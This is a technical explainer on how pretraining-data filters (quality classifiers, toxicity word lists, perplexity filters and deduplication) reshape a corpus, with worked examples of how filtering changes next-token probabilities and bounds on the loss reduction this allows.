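FastText, the tool behind the DataComp-LM filter, learns a weight for every word and every pair of neighboring words. It averages the weights over the page, and a higher average gives a higher score. Suppose "because" has a weight of +3 and "discount" a weight of −3. On a page of 500 words, replacing one "because" with "discount" lowers the average by only 0.012 (ignoring the pairs), which changes whether the filter keeps the page only if its score is very close to the threshold. "Discount" becomes rarer in the filtered corpus mainly because pages that contain it also tend to contain "buy", "shipping" and other words with negative weights.

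The weights come from examples, so they depend on what the developers count as a good page. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a good page is one that resembles benchmark questions. The method ranks pages by this resemblance and trains a fastText classifier to tell the top 10% from the rest. A filter like this probably favors exam-style explanations over diary entries, even well-written ones.

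The FineWeb-Edu classifier uses an embedding model to convert a page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear regression to convert those numbers into a grade. Penedo and colleagues fitted the regression to 410,000 of Llama's grades and left the embedding model unchanged. Because the embedding depends on the whole text, a word has no fixed weight and can raise the grade of one page while lowering that of another.

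The instructions given to Llama show which pages the classifier learned to score highly. A page gets its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements. It gets the third for being coherent and introducing concepts from a school curriculum, and the fifth for suiting primary or grade school teaching perfectly, with no complex material. Penedo and colleagues aimed the grades at school level to avoid favoring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. Adding a set of exercises to a page about bees would probably raise its grade, while adding a syrup advertisement or a table of enzyme measurements would lower it.

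The classifier changes the mix of topics. In a comparison of 50,000 pages from FineWeb with 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu, education, history, culture and politics take up a larger share of the FineWeb-Edu sample, while business, finance, law, entertainment, travel and real estate take up a smaller share.

### Hard thresholds and soft sampling

The simplest decision rule is a threshold. FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3 applies to scores rounded to whole numbers, so a(x) is 1 for raw scores of about 2.5 or higher and 0 for lower scores. DCLM-baseline, the corpus built with the DataComp-LM filter, instead keeps the top 10% of its base documents by fastText score (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025, *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*).

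A cutoff at a fixed score can give a very different acceptance rate from a cutoff at a fixed percentage. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of English web filters, found that regression-based classifiers give most Common Crawl pages low scores, so a cutoff halfway up the scale can remove far more than half of the pages. A percentage cutoff sets the acceptance rate in advance, but it works badly when many pages have the same score. Because of such ties, *AboutMe* could not cut off exactly the bottom 10% for two language-identification tools and used cutoffs at 5.2% and 8.7% instead.

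GPT-3's developers used a softer rule, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives as a line of code. For each page, the program draws a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter α = 9 and keeps the page if the number exceeds 1 minus the page's score. The NumPy function in that line produces numbers from 0 upward, and the chance that a draw exceeds t is (1 + t)^−α. Substituting 1 − s for t, where s is the score, gives

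a(x) = (2 − s)^−α.

*The Pile* (2021), which documents an 800-gigabyte open corpus, used the same rule with α = 3. The retention probabilities follow from the formula:

| Score | a(x) for GPT-3 (α = 9) | a(x) for the Pile (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.125 |

The filter kept 59% of pages in the Pile's own crawl data with α = 1, 24% with α = 3 and 6% with α = 9. The Pile's developers chose 3 because it gave the amount of text they needed. OpenAI chose 9 to match the scores of the Reddit-linked pages it used as examples of high-quality text.

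Unlike a hard threshold, GPT-3's rule never reduces the probability of a continuation to zero, because even a page with a score of 0 has one chance in 512 of being kept. OpenAI did this deliberately to include some documents unlike its reference texts. Most of the newer pipelines discussed so far use thresholds, although Dolma 3, like GPT-3, grades pages more finely than keeping or discarding them, by including extra copies of better pages.

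### What quality classifiers favor

The best evidence on GPT-3's filter comes from a reconstruction by Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022). In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, they followed OpenAI's description to train a classifier that distinguishes Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from raw Common Crawl. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, and used a regression on 10,000 of the opinion pieces to estimate how the score, from 0 to 1, varies with an article's features.

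| Feature of the article | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| About Trump and the presidential election | +0.35 |
| About sports | +0.25 |
| About music | +0.11 |
| About Christmas, dresses and holidays | −0.06 |
| Contains a first- or second-person pronoun | −0.05 |
| Twice as many tokens | +0.09 |

The topic figures are relative to articles about food. All the features together explain about a third of the variation in scores, so the table leaves out most of what affects the classifier's scores.

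Under GPT-3's rule, a small difference in score can greatly change an article's chance of being kept. An article that scores 0.60 and has no "I" or "you" in it has a chance of 1.4^−9, or 4.8%. A similar article with such a pronoun would score 0.054 lower and have a 3.4% chance, a relative drop of almost 30%. An article twice as long as the first would score 0.088 higher and have an 8.7% chance. The filter would therefore make first- and second-person pronouns rarer and texts less likely to end early. These figures are only illustrative, because the regression compares different articles and doesn't show the effect of changing the pronouns in one of them.

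The classifier also gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban ZIP codes. Its only input was the text, so these differences must come through topics and wording. Gururangan and colleagues found that the scores didn't align with other measures of quality, such as literary awards or the factual reliability of news sources.

Filters also score dialects differently. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text in African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans use, and in what they call White Mainstream English. On average, 13 of the 16 gave the African American Language texts scores that made removal more likely. Two of the three exceptions included Wikipedia among their examples of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is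 mostly in White Mainstream English.

There are two reasons to doubt the size of this effect. First, the team selected texts to which an automatic dialect classifier, developed on Twitter posts, gave a probability of at least 0.8. Native speakers read a sample of C4 pages selected by the same classifier and found features of the dialect in only 31% of those with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many pages without such features were lists of search terms or names of rappers, and a good filter would remove keyword lists in any dialect. Second, the African American Language texts were about a third shorter on average, and the school newspapers suggest that at least one kind of classifier gives shorter texts lower scores.

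A second test by Deas and colleagues avoids part of this problem by using sources of known origin. Eleven of the 16 filters favored transcripts of spoken African American Language over hip-hop lyrics and social-media posts. But such transcripts are rare online, so favoring them does little to increase the dialect's share of a web corpus. The dialect classifier assigns about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb to the dialect, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Some of this thirtyfold reduction may again come from the removal of keyword lists.

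### Toxicity filters

A word list gives the same kind of retention function as the curly-bracket rule, with a(x) equal to 0 if any listed word appears on the page. The C4 pipeline used such a list, so the correct probability of a listed word in C4 is zero after every prefix.

When a listed word consists of several tokens, the token that completes it has zero probability after the earlier ones. Suppose "bloody" is on the list and the model processes it as "blood" followed by "y". The token "blood" can still appear in the corpus, as in "blood test", but "y" can no longer follow it to make "bloody". The probability of "blood" also falls in contexts where it mostly began "bloody". The filter removes pages that quote the word in a court report as well as pages that use it as an insult.

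The list also affects words that are not on it. It removes about 8% of all documents in C4, reducing the total from 395 million to 365 million. Among the documents that the dialect classifier labeled as African American Language, it removes 37%, reducing the number from 447,032 to 280,604, according to counts by Deas and colleagues.

A word list can also change how often grammatical constructions appear in the corpus. Speakers of African American Language can leave out "is" or "are", as in "he running". An automatic tool found this feature more often than any other dialect feature in the labeled documents before the word list was applied, and far less often afterward. The list contains no grammar rules, but pages with this construction are more likely to contain a listed word elsewhere, so filtering makes "running" less likely after "he".

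Altered spellings can get past the list. Deas and colleagues found pages in C4 where writers had misspelled a listed word or replaced some of its letters with asterisks. Filtering therefore makes these spellings a larger share of the continuations in contexts where people would often use the word.

A toxicity classifier has a more gradual effect than a word list because it scores the whole document. A rude word raises the toxicity score, but a(x) falls to 0 only if the score passes a threshold. The word becomes rarer without disappearing, by an amount that depends on the text that usually surrounds it. The classifier may keep a court report that contains the word but remove a string of insults. It can also remove a page that is abusive throughout but contains no listed word. Some pipelines combine the two approaches, including the one behind the original Dolma, a predecessor of Dolma 3.

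### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter scores a page with a separate language model, called the reference model. If r is the probability that the reference model gives to each token, the score of a page with N tokens is

s(x) = −(1/N) × Σ ln r(token | prefix),

and a(x) is 1 if s(x) is below a threshold. This is the same formula as the training loss, with the reference model's probabilities in place of those of the model in training. Each token adds its own loss to the page's total, so a token that the reference model finds unlikely reduces the page's chance of passing.

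For example, suppose "The kettle boiled dry." is a complete page and the reference model assigns its tokens the invented probabilities from the first section. The page scores 3.36 nats per token, so a filter with a threshold of 3.2 discards it. Suppose the model also gives "over" a probability of 0.10 after "The kettle boiled", compared with 0.02 for "dry". If the full stop has the same probability as before, "The kettle boiled over." scores 3.04 and stays, so the filter removes "dry" and keeps "over" after the same prefix.

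The threshold of 3.2 nats per token also limits a five-token page to a total loss of 16 nats. "The kettle" accounts for 9.91 of those, so the remaining three tokens can add at most 6.09. Among pages of the same length that pass, unusual openings therefore tend to have more predictable continuations than they do in the base distribution. A single word matters much less on a long page. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a word with a loss of 10 nats adds only 0.01 to the average.

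The method became popular through *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), a pipeline for extracting text from Common Crawl in many languages. Its reference models were trained on Wikipedia and predict each token from the four before it. They can't detect contradictions between paragraphs if every short stretch reads like Wikipedia.

Wenzek and colleagues divided the pages in each language into three equal parts by perplexity. News articles and other well-written texts were mostly in the lowest-perplexity part. The highest-perplexity part contained lists of keywords, but also valid text with an unusual vocabulary, such as conversational blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. The team discarded nothing based on these scores, because some of the unusual text might be useful. The developers of CC-100 later used the scores to discard text. Such a filter makes casual speech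 and technical terms rarer along with the spam. It also leaves text that is easier for similar models to predict, even if they have learned nothing about the filter.

Other perplexity filters remove text at both ends of the scale. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one that discards the pages whose perplexity is farthest from the median, as measured by a reference model trained on the corpus being filtered. Very predictable pages, such as those that repeat one phrase, can therefore fail too. An unexpected word makes such a page more likely to pass, whereas under a one-sided threshold it could only make the page less likely to pass.

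Seo and colleagues propose a faster replacement that needs no reference model. It looks up how frequent each token is in the whole corpus, then calculates two numbers for each page: the mean of its tokens' log frequencies and the standard deviation of their raw frequencies. It discards pages far from the median on either number. An extreme mean identifies pages full of line breaks, foreign text or special characters, and an extreme standard deviation often identifies lists of nouns that don't form sentences.

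This took 15 minutes on a corpus of 6 billion tokens, compared with 216 GPU hours for the perplexity filter. When each filter discarded its most extreme 10% of pages, nearly half of the pages discarded for extreme means were also discarded for extreme perplexity. If the two measures were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 10%. Only the perplexity filter is sensitive to word order. Shuffling the words of a page usually makes its perplexity much worse, but neither of the new numbers changes if the tokens stay the same. A common word in an absurd position therefore makes a page more likely to fail the perplexity filter, but not the faster one.

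The team also mixed Chinese pages into an English corpus. When the Chinese text was 1% as large as the English, nearly all of it fell among the 10% of pages with the most extreme means. Once it was more than 20% as large, about a tenth did, as expected by chance. The Chinese pages had not changed, but their tokens had become less rare in the corpus as a whole, so a(x) here depends on other pages as well as on x.

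### Deduplication

Under deduplication, the dependence on other pages is the whole point. Suppose a corpus of N pages contains n(x) exact copies of a text x, and the program finds all of them and keeps one at random. Each copy then has a retention probability of

a(x) = 1/n(x).

Before deduplication, x makes up n(x)/N of the corpus. Multiplying this by a(x) gives 1/N, however many copies there were. Every distinct text is therefore equally common after deduplication. If a corpus of 100 pages has 60 copies of one text, 10 of another and 30 unique pages, deduplication leaves 32 pages. The most copied text falls from 60% of the corpus to about 3%, and the unique pages rise from 30% to about 94%.

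*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case from C4. A garbled 61-word passage about wedding design, which begins "by combining fantastic ideas, interesting arrangements", appears 61,036 times in the training set. The formula applies here only if the program counts and removes copies of the passage rather than of whole pages.

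Suppose that "by combining fantastic ideas, interesting" also appears once in each of 10 other passages, all different, and that none continues with "arrangements". Before deduplication, the correct probability of "arrangements" after this prefix is 61,036/61,046, or 99.98%. Afterward it is 1/11, or 9%, so a perfect predictor's loss on "arrangements" rises from almost nothing to 2.40 nats. In general, deduplication makes a text less likely to continue in the same way as a widely copied one.

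Most duplicates are far less common than this. When Lee and colleagues grouped near-identical whole pages, most groups in C4, about 1.8 million, had only two members. Only 280 had more than 5,000, and the largest had 250,933. Many near-copies in C4 came from computer-generated templates, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the countries, dates and number of flights. In news collections, near-copies were often the same article on several sites.

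The formula is limited because the retention function describes the selection rule, while the model learns from only one outcome of that rule. Suppose 1,000 flight advertisements share a template and differ only in which of 50 countries they name, and the program keeps one at random. Averaged over all the pages it could have kept, the probability of each country after the shared wording is the same as before. But the actual corpus contains only one of the advertisements, so only its country follows that wording.

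Programs also miss some copies. The settings that Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb have a 77% chance of detecting a pair of pages that are 75% similar, and an almost 99% chance if the pages are 85% similar. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) provides indirect evidence that programs miss copies of the most repeated texts. In tests on the models that Lee and colleagues had trained, removing exact duplicates reduced memorization from 3.6% to 1.2% of sequences that originally appeared fewer than 35 times, but did not reduce it for sequences that appeared more than about 100 times. The paper suggests that this is because no method that works on hundreds of gigabytes of text finds every copy. If so, several copies of the most repeated texts remain, and a(x) for them is higher than 1/n(x).

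### How much to flatten

Developers also have to decide how widely to search for copies, because Common Crawl often captures the same page again in later snapshots. If a page appears once in each of 20 snapshots, searching all of them together leaves one copy. Searching each snapshot separately leaves all 20, which gives the page 20 times the weight of one captured only once.

For FineWeb, removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots together left 4 trillion tokens, while removing them within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion. Penedo and colleagues expected the wider search to give better models, but models trained on its output did little better than models trained without deduplication. The separate searches gave clearly better results. Milder ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address, all made the results worse. The team suspects that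 the main benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm. This fits their earlier finding that pages from 2013 that recurred in other snapshots were better than those that did not.

Fang and colleagues tested more directly whether the number of copies is a sign of quality. They used DCLM-baseline, which still contains many duplicates because its developers searched for them only within separate parts of the corpus. They selected 138 billion of its 3.8 trillion tokens in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. The table gives the average score on 22 benchmark tasks and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives about 25.

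| Selection method | 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop whole groups of copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Keep one copy of each text, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random from all documents | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each text that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Keep one copy of each text with the best combined rank | 46.1 | 46.0 |

The second and third methods both produce few duplicates because the sample is small compared with the corpus. But the third method samples randomly from all documents, so a text with 10 copies is about 10 times as likely to be included as a unique text. The second method removes duplicates first, which gives both texts the same chance. The third method's better results therefore suggest that texts with many copies are better on average in this corpus. This probably depends on the classifier that had already removed 90% of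 the documents. In raw web text, the number of copies would be a poor guide to quality, as the passage about wedding design shows.

The last method in the table uses the original frequencies to help rank the texts, but doesn't preserve them. Fang and colleagues choose a target number of copies t for each text, based on the worse of its two ranks, by classifier score and by number of copies. If a text has n copies, the program goes through them t times and includes each with probability 1/n, so the expected number included is t. In the table, t is 1 for the highest-ranked texts and 0 for the rest. How often a text appears in the training corpus then depends on the developers' ranking, and only indirectly on how many websites copied it.

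The best targets depend on how much text is available. In another experiment, the team again selected 138 billion tokens, but from a pool of only 280 billion with many duplicates. Increasing the target gradually with the classifier score, up to five copies for the highest-scoring texts, gave 41.2 on the 22 tasks. Taking as many different texts as possible, which meant repeating each about three times, gave 40.4.

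## How a filter changes the next-token probabilities

The four-step argument shows that a filter generally changes the correct next-token probabilities, but not by how much. A formula gives the size of the change at any prefix.

### The formula

Here c is a prefix, h(c) is its acceptance probability, v is a possible next token, and cv is the prefix with that token added. For a soft filter, h(c) is the average of a(x) over the base documents that begin with c.

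In the hospital example, Bayes' rule related the side-effect rate among the remaining patients to the rate among all patients. With the prefix as the input and the next token as the target, it gives

q(v | c) = p(v | c) × h(cv) / h(c).

If adding the token v after the context c makes a document twice as likely to pass the filter, v follows c twice as often in the filtered corpus as in the base text.

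We can also get this result by counting documents. Documents that begin with c make up a share p(c) of the base documents, and a fraction h(c) of them pass, so they make up p(c) h(c) / Z of the filtered documents. Likewise, documents that begin with cv make up p(cv) h(cv) / Z. Dividing the second share by the first cancels Z and gives the formula.

In the bee example, h is 0.5 after the opening sentence. Suppose that all 50 explanations continue with "First" and all 50 advertisements with "Our". The classifier keeps 40 of the explanations and 10 of the advertisements, so h is 0.8 after "First" and 0.2 after "Our". The formula gives

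- "First": 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8
- "Our": 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.2

The value of h at a prefix is the average of its values after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' base probabilities. Here, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The new probabilities therefore still add up to 1, and if h differs between the possible next tokens, some become more likely and others less likely.

If h has the same value after every possible next token, that value equals the average, h(c), so the fraction in the formula is 1 and the filter doesn't change the next-token probabilities. This always happens when h(c) is 1, because every continuation then passes the filter.

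Because h cannot exceed 1, filtering can multiply a token's probability by at most 1/h(c). For example, if half of the documents with a given prefix pass the filter, the probability of any next token can at most double.

### Doob's h-transform

Probability theorists call this construction Doob's h-transform. *The Doob-h transform*, a university page, illustrates it with a random walk on a grid that has a target and walls. Here h is the probability that the walker will reach the target before hitting a wall, so it is 1 at the target and 0 at the walls. Multiplying the probability of each step by the ratio of h after the step to h before it gives the step probabilities for walkers that reach the target. These walkers tend to turn away from a wall before they touch it, because h is low near the walls.

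A document is like one of these walks, with tokens as steps and the filter's decision at the end. The only complication is that a document's chances can depend on everything written so far, not just on its current position as the walker's do.

Researchers use the same formula to make language models produce text that meets a requirement. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, derive it for models that must write in a formal language such as SQL. Popular tools for this task instead use a mask: at each step, they set the probability of any token that would make a valid text impossible to zero, then rescale the other probabilities.

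Alpay and Senturk give a small example in which the two methods disagree. The only valid texts are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and with "b" 40% of the time. After "a" it has a 10% chance of finishing a valid text, and after "b" only a 1% chance. A mask leaves the probability of "b" at 0.4, because a text that starts with "b" can still turn out valid. But the model produces a valid text 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 6.4% of the time, so among valid texts the share that start with "b" is

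0.4 × 0.01 / 0.064 = 0.0625.

They prove that a mask gives the correct probabilities at a prefix only if h is the same after every token the mask allows. A corpus filter works like the h-transform rather than the mask. If a developer generated a large corpus with this model and discarded the invalid texts, 6.25% of the remaining texts would begin with "b".

Yang and Klein (2021) had used the formula earlier, in *FUDGE*, without calling it an h-transform. They trained classifiers to predict from the beginning of a text whether the finished text would have a desired property. Their program multiplies the language model's probability for each candidate token by the classifier's prediction, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

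In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet with a ten-syllable line. One line had to rhyme with "fear", and after seven syllables the model could have written "clear", which rhymes but would have come too early. It wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable. Although "pretty" doesn't rhyme with "fear", it raises the chance that the finished line will rhyme.

Given the opening lines of 154 Shakespeare couplets, the unaided language model never met all the requirements for meter, rhyme and sentence ending, while the program with the classifiers met them all 44% of the time. With exact values of h it would have succeeded every time, so the failures come from errors in the classifiers and from shortcuts such as considering only the 200 most likely tokens.

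Yang and Klein's training method would also work for estimating a corpus filter's h. They labeled every prefix of a text with the outcome for the complete text. A developer could likewise label every prefix of a document with the filter's decision on the whole document, but would need the discarded documents as well as the kept ones.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match for soft filters. It reweights a language model's texts by a whole-text score that need not be 0 or 1. The ideal adjustment at each prefix is the expected score of the finished text. Multiplying all the scores by a constant makes no difference, as with Dolma 3's repeated pages.

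Calculating h exactly is usually impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes exact generation under such constraints as generally intractable. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) instead estimates the chance of success with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model, while still taking the token probabilities from the language model.

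A model trained on a filtered corpus can avoid this calculation by learning that corpus's token frequencies.

### A filter on documents of ten tokens

h is easy to calculate in a small example. Suppose every document has ten independent tokens, each "a" with probability 0.9 or "b" with probability 0.1. The filter keeps a document if it contains at most one b. This is like a rule that allows one rude word per page.

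A document has no b with probability 0.9^10 = 0.349, and exactly one with probability 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 = 0.387. The acceptance rate Z is the sum of these, 0.736. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible documents can pass, but they are the most common ones.

Before the first token, h equals Z. If the first token is b, the other nine all have to be a, so h falls to 0.9^9 = 0.387. The filtered probability that a document starts with b is therefore

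0.1 × 0.387 / 0.736 = 0.053.

This is about half the base probability, even though the filter allows one b. The filter rejects a document that starts with b if another b follows, so it rejects these documents more often than ones that start with a.

The table shows how the probability of b changes with the prefix. In the base distribution it is always 0.1.

| Prefix | h | Filtered probability of b next |
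|---|---|---|
| (start of the document) | 0.736 | 0.053 |
| a | 0.775 | 0.056 |
| aaaaa | 0.919 | 0.071 |
| aaaaaaaaa | 1 | 0.100 |
| b | 0.387 | 0 |

After nine a's, the document passes the filter whatever the last token is, so the probability of b returns to its base value. After a b, another b has probability zero. The first and second tokens are independent in the base distribution, but the filter makes them dependent because the first now determines whether the second can be a b.

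No accepted document begins with two b's, so h is 0 for that prefix. The formula then divides zero by zero, and the filtered corpus does not define correct next-token probabilities.

### Three predictors on the accepted documents

Three predictors of these documents show how much of the gain comes from tracking what a document already contains:

| Predictor | Probability of b before the first b | Probability of b after it | Loss in nats per document |
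|---|---|---|---|
| Base frequencies | 0.100 | 0.100 | 2.210 |
| Refitted frequencies | 0.053 | 0.053 | 2.062 |
| Exact inference | 0.053, rising to 0.100 | 0 | 1.904 |

The first predictor knows the base distribution but ignores the filter. Accepted documents contain an average of 0.526 b's and 9.474 a's, so its loss is

9.474 × 0.105 + 0.526 × 2.303 = 2.210 nats.

The refitted predictor gives b a probability of about 5.3%, which is the share of b's in accepted text (0.526 out of 10). It has no memory, so this probability stays the same even after a b has appeared. Its loss is 0.148 nats lower than the first predictor's.

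Exact inference uses the h formula at every step. It assigns a probability of 0.474 to the document with no b and 0.053 to each of the ten documents with one b. These are their true shares of the accepted text, so no predictor can have a lower average loss. The total gain over the base frequencies is 0.306 nats per document, or 0.031 per token.

About half of this gain (48%) therefore comes from counting b's in the accepted text, without any inference about whether the current document will pass. Most of the rest comes from tracking whether a b has already appeared. A predictor that tracked only this would give b a probability of 0.069 before the first b and zero afterward. Its loss would be 1.915 nats, achieving 96% of the possible gain.

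A predictor that applies the rule as a mask works less well. It keeps b's base probability of 0.1 until a b appears, then gives b a probability of zero. It never predicts a forbidden document, but its loss is 1.961 nats because it gives b too high a probability at the start.

The exact percentages depend on the example, but they show that a model can achieve most of the reduction in loss that a filter makes possible by learning simple regularities in the accepted text. A lower loss on that text is therefore weak evidence that the model estimates a document's chance of passing the filter.

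### Where in a document the gain falls

Taking logarithms of the formula gives the gain on a single token, which is the loss of an ideal predictor of the base distribution minus the loss of one that also knows the filter:

ln q(v | c) − ln p(v | c) = ln h(cv) − ln h(c).

The gain on each token is the change in ln h, so the gains over a whole document add up to the final value of ln h minus its starting value, ln Z. With a hard filter, h is 1 at the end of every accepted document, so ln h is 0 and the total gain is −ln Z. In the ten-token example, the total is −ln 0.736 = 0.306. The total is the same for every accepted document, regardless of length, which limits how much a model can gain by knowing the filter.

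With a soft filter, the total for a document x is ln a(x) − ln Z, which varies between documents. The rule used for GPT-3 kept 6% of the pages in the Pile's crawl data. A page with a score of 1 always passes, so its total is −ln 0.06, or 2.81 nats. A page with a score of 0 passes with probability 1/512, so its total is −3.42 nats. Such pages are about 31 times rarer in the filtered corpus than in the base text, and a predictor that accounts for the filter assigns them correspondingly lower probability.

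How the total is spread over a document depends on when the outcome becomes clear. Suppose a hard filter keeps 10% of pages. On one accepted page, h rises to 0.6 by the end of the opening paragraph, to 0.95 by the middle of the page and to 1 by the end:

| Part of the page | h before | h after | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| Rest of the first half | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
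| Second half | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |

More than three quarters of the gain comes in the opening paragraph. Each doubling of h adds 0.69 nats, so once h has passed one half, less than 0.69 nats of gain remains for the rest of the page, regardless of its length.

Filters that read only the beginning of a page are an extreme case. If a classifier reads only the first 512 tokens, h is either 0 or 1 after them. The whole gain then falls within those tokens, as long as they are still in the model's context when it predicts the rest.

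The ten-token filter has the opposite pattern. A second b can appear as late as the last token, so a document with one b can still be rejected at the end. Averaged over accepted documents, the gain rises from 0.015 nats on the first token to 0.050 on the last, and about two thirds of the total gain comes in the second half.

### Why the gain on a token can be negative

A document can pass the filter even though some of its tokens lowered its chance of passing. Consider the accepted document aabaaaaaaa:

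| Token | Base probability | Filtered probability | h afterward | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (a) | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.775 | 0.051 |
| 2nd (a) | 0.9 | 0.944 | 0.813 | 0.048 |
| 3rd (b) | 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.478 | −0.531 |
| 4th to 10th (a), each | 0.9 | 1 | rises to 1 | 0.105 |

On the third token, the predictor that accounts for the filter does worse than the one that ignores it. It gave b a low probability because more than half of the documents that begin with "aab" fail the filter, though this one passes. Every remaining token must then be a, and the predictor's small gains on those seven tokens more than make up for the loss. The net gain is again 0.306 nats.

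The curly-bracket rule could produce much larger swings. Suppose it keeps 97% of all pages, but keeps a page containing "int main()" only in the 10% of cases where no bracket comes next. On an accepted page with this phrase, h falls from 0.97 to 0.1 by the end of the phrase. A predictor that knows the rule therefore gives the phrase a lower probability than one that doesn't, and loses 2.27 nats. The next token is not a bracket, so h rises to 1. The predictor gives that token a higher probability and gains 2.30 nats. Its net gain over the whole page is only 0.03 nats.

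Zhao and colleagues illustrate the same kind of movement with book reviews that a program steers toward positive sentiment. When the adjustments are ideal, the ratio between successive values rises or falls with the sentiment of the text as it develops.

The average gain over all accepted documents that begin with a given prefix is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the filtered next-token probabilities from the base ones. This average is therefore never negative, although the gain on a single token can be.

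## The most that knowing the filter can lower the loss

Knowing the filter can greatly raise or lower the loss on a single token, but there is a limit to how much it can lower the total loss on a document. This limit does not grow with the document's length, because the filter makes only one decision per document. For a web page of ordinary length, the limit is a few thousandths of a nat per token.

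### The ceiling on the gain

Recall that the total gain on a document x follows directly from q(x) = a(x) p(x) / Z:

ln q(x) − ln p(x) = ln a(x) − ln Z.

The retention probability a(x) is at most 1, so ln a(x) is at most 0 and no document can gain more than −ln Z. For example, if a filter keeps one page in eight, a page can become at most eight times as common in the filtered corpus as in the base text. A predictor that knows the filter can raise the page's probability by the same factor, which lowers the loss on that page by at most ln 8, or 2.08 nats.

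The average gain over the filtered corpus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. Averaging both sides of the equation gives

KL(q‖p) = −ln Z + average of ln a(x) over the filtered corpus.

Under a hard filter, a(x) is 1 for every page in the corpus, so the last term is zero and the average gain equals the ceiling. Under a soft filter, the last term is negative, so the average gain is below the ceiling.

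The reduction in loss can even be zero. If a program keeps one page in 25 at random, the ceiling is −ln 0.04, or 3.22 nats, but ln a(x) is −3.22 for every page and the two terms cancel. Deduplication gives a reduction between zero and the ceiling. In the earlier example, it reduced a corpus of 100 pages to 32, which gives a ceiling of 1.14 nats. The loss falls by that much on each of the 30 unique pages. It rises by 2.95 nats on the text that had 60 copies and by 1.16 on the one that had 10, because both are now rarer. The average reduction over the 32 pages is 0.94 nats.

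### Filters in sequence

If a page has to pass two filters, the overall acceptance rate is Z₁ × Z₂, where Z₁ is the share of raw pages that pass the first filter and Z₂ is the share of those that also pass the second. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the two ceilings add up, but only if Z₂ is measured on pages that passed the first filter. If two classifiers keep the same 10% of the raw pages, the second removes nothing more, and the ceiling for the pair is 2.30 nats, the same as for one of them.

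In the web pipeline in *Olmo 3*, the rules on URLs, text and language keep 38.7 billion of 252.6 billion documents, for a ceiling of 1.88 nats. Removing exact copies leaves 12.8 billion and adds 1.11 nats. Removing near-copies leaves 9.8 billion and adds 0.27. Removing repeated passages leaves 9.7 billion and adds only 0.01, but this calculation ignores the edits that step makes to the surviving pages. The total so far is 3.26 nats.

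The gain from the last step is harder to calculate because the developers drop some pages and repeat others. The final mix contains 3.15 billion different web documents, about a third of the deduplicated pool, which would add 1.12 nats if all of them were equally common. The pool has 8.14 trillion tokens and the model trains on 4.51 trillion, so the average token in the pool appears 0.55 times. A page that appears seven times, the maximum, is therefore 12.6 times as common relative to other text as it was in the pool, a gain of ln 12.6, or 2.54 nats. This makes the maximum gain for the whole pipeline about 5.8 nats per document, or 0.007 nats per token on a page of 842 tokens, the average length in the pool.

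Few documents come near this figure in the deduplication steps, where the gain is high only for pages without copies. Knowing the deduplication rule also wouldn't be enough to predict which of several near-copies the program happened to keep.

### The bound on harm

The same equation limits how much a predictor can lose by accounting for the filter on a document that the filter rarely keeps. Suppose every document has at least a probability e of being kept. Since Z is at most 1, −ln Z is never negative, and so

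ln q(x) − ln p(x) ≥ ln a(x) ≥ ln e.

The loss on a document therefore rises by at most −ln e. Under GPT-3's rule, e is 1/512, so the bound is 6.24 nats per document. This bound is loose because it omits the term −ln Z. With that term included, the largest possible increase on the Pile's crawl data is 3.42 nats, the value found earlier for a page with a score of 0.

A hard filter has no such limit. It always rejects some documents, so e is 0 and −ln e is infinite. The loss becomes infinite at the first token that makes acceptance impossible, such as a curly bracket under the C4 rule. Real language models give every token some positive probability, so their loss on rejected text is finite, but we can't infer its size from the bound.

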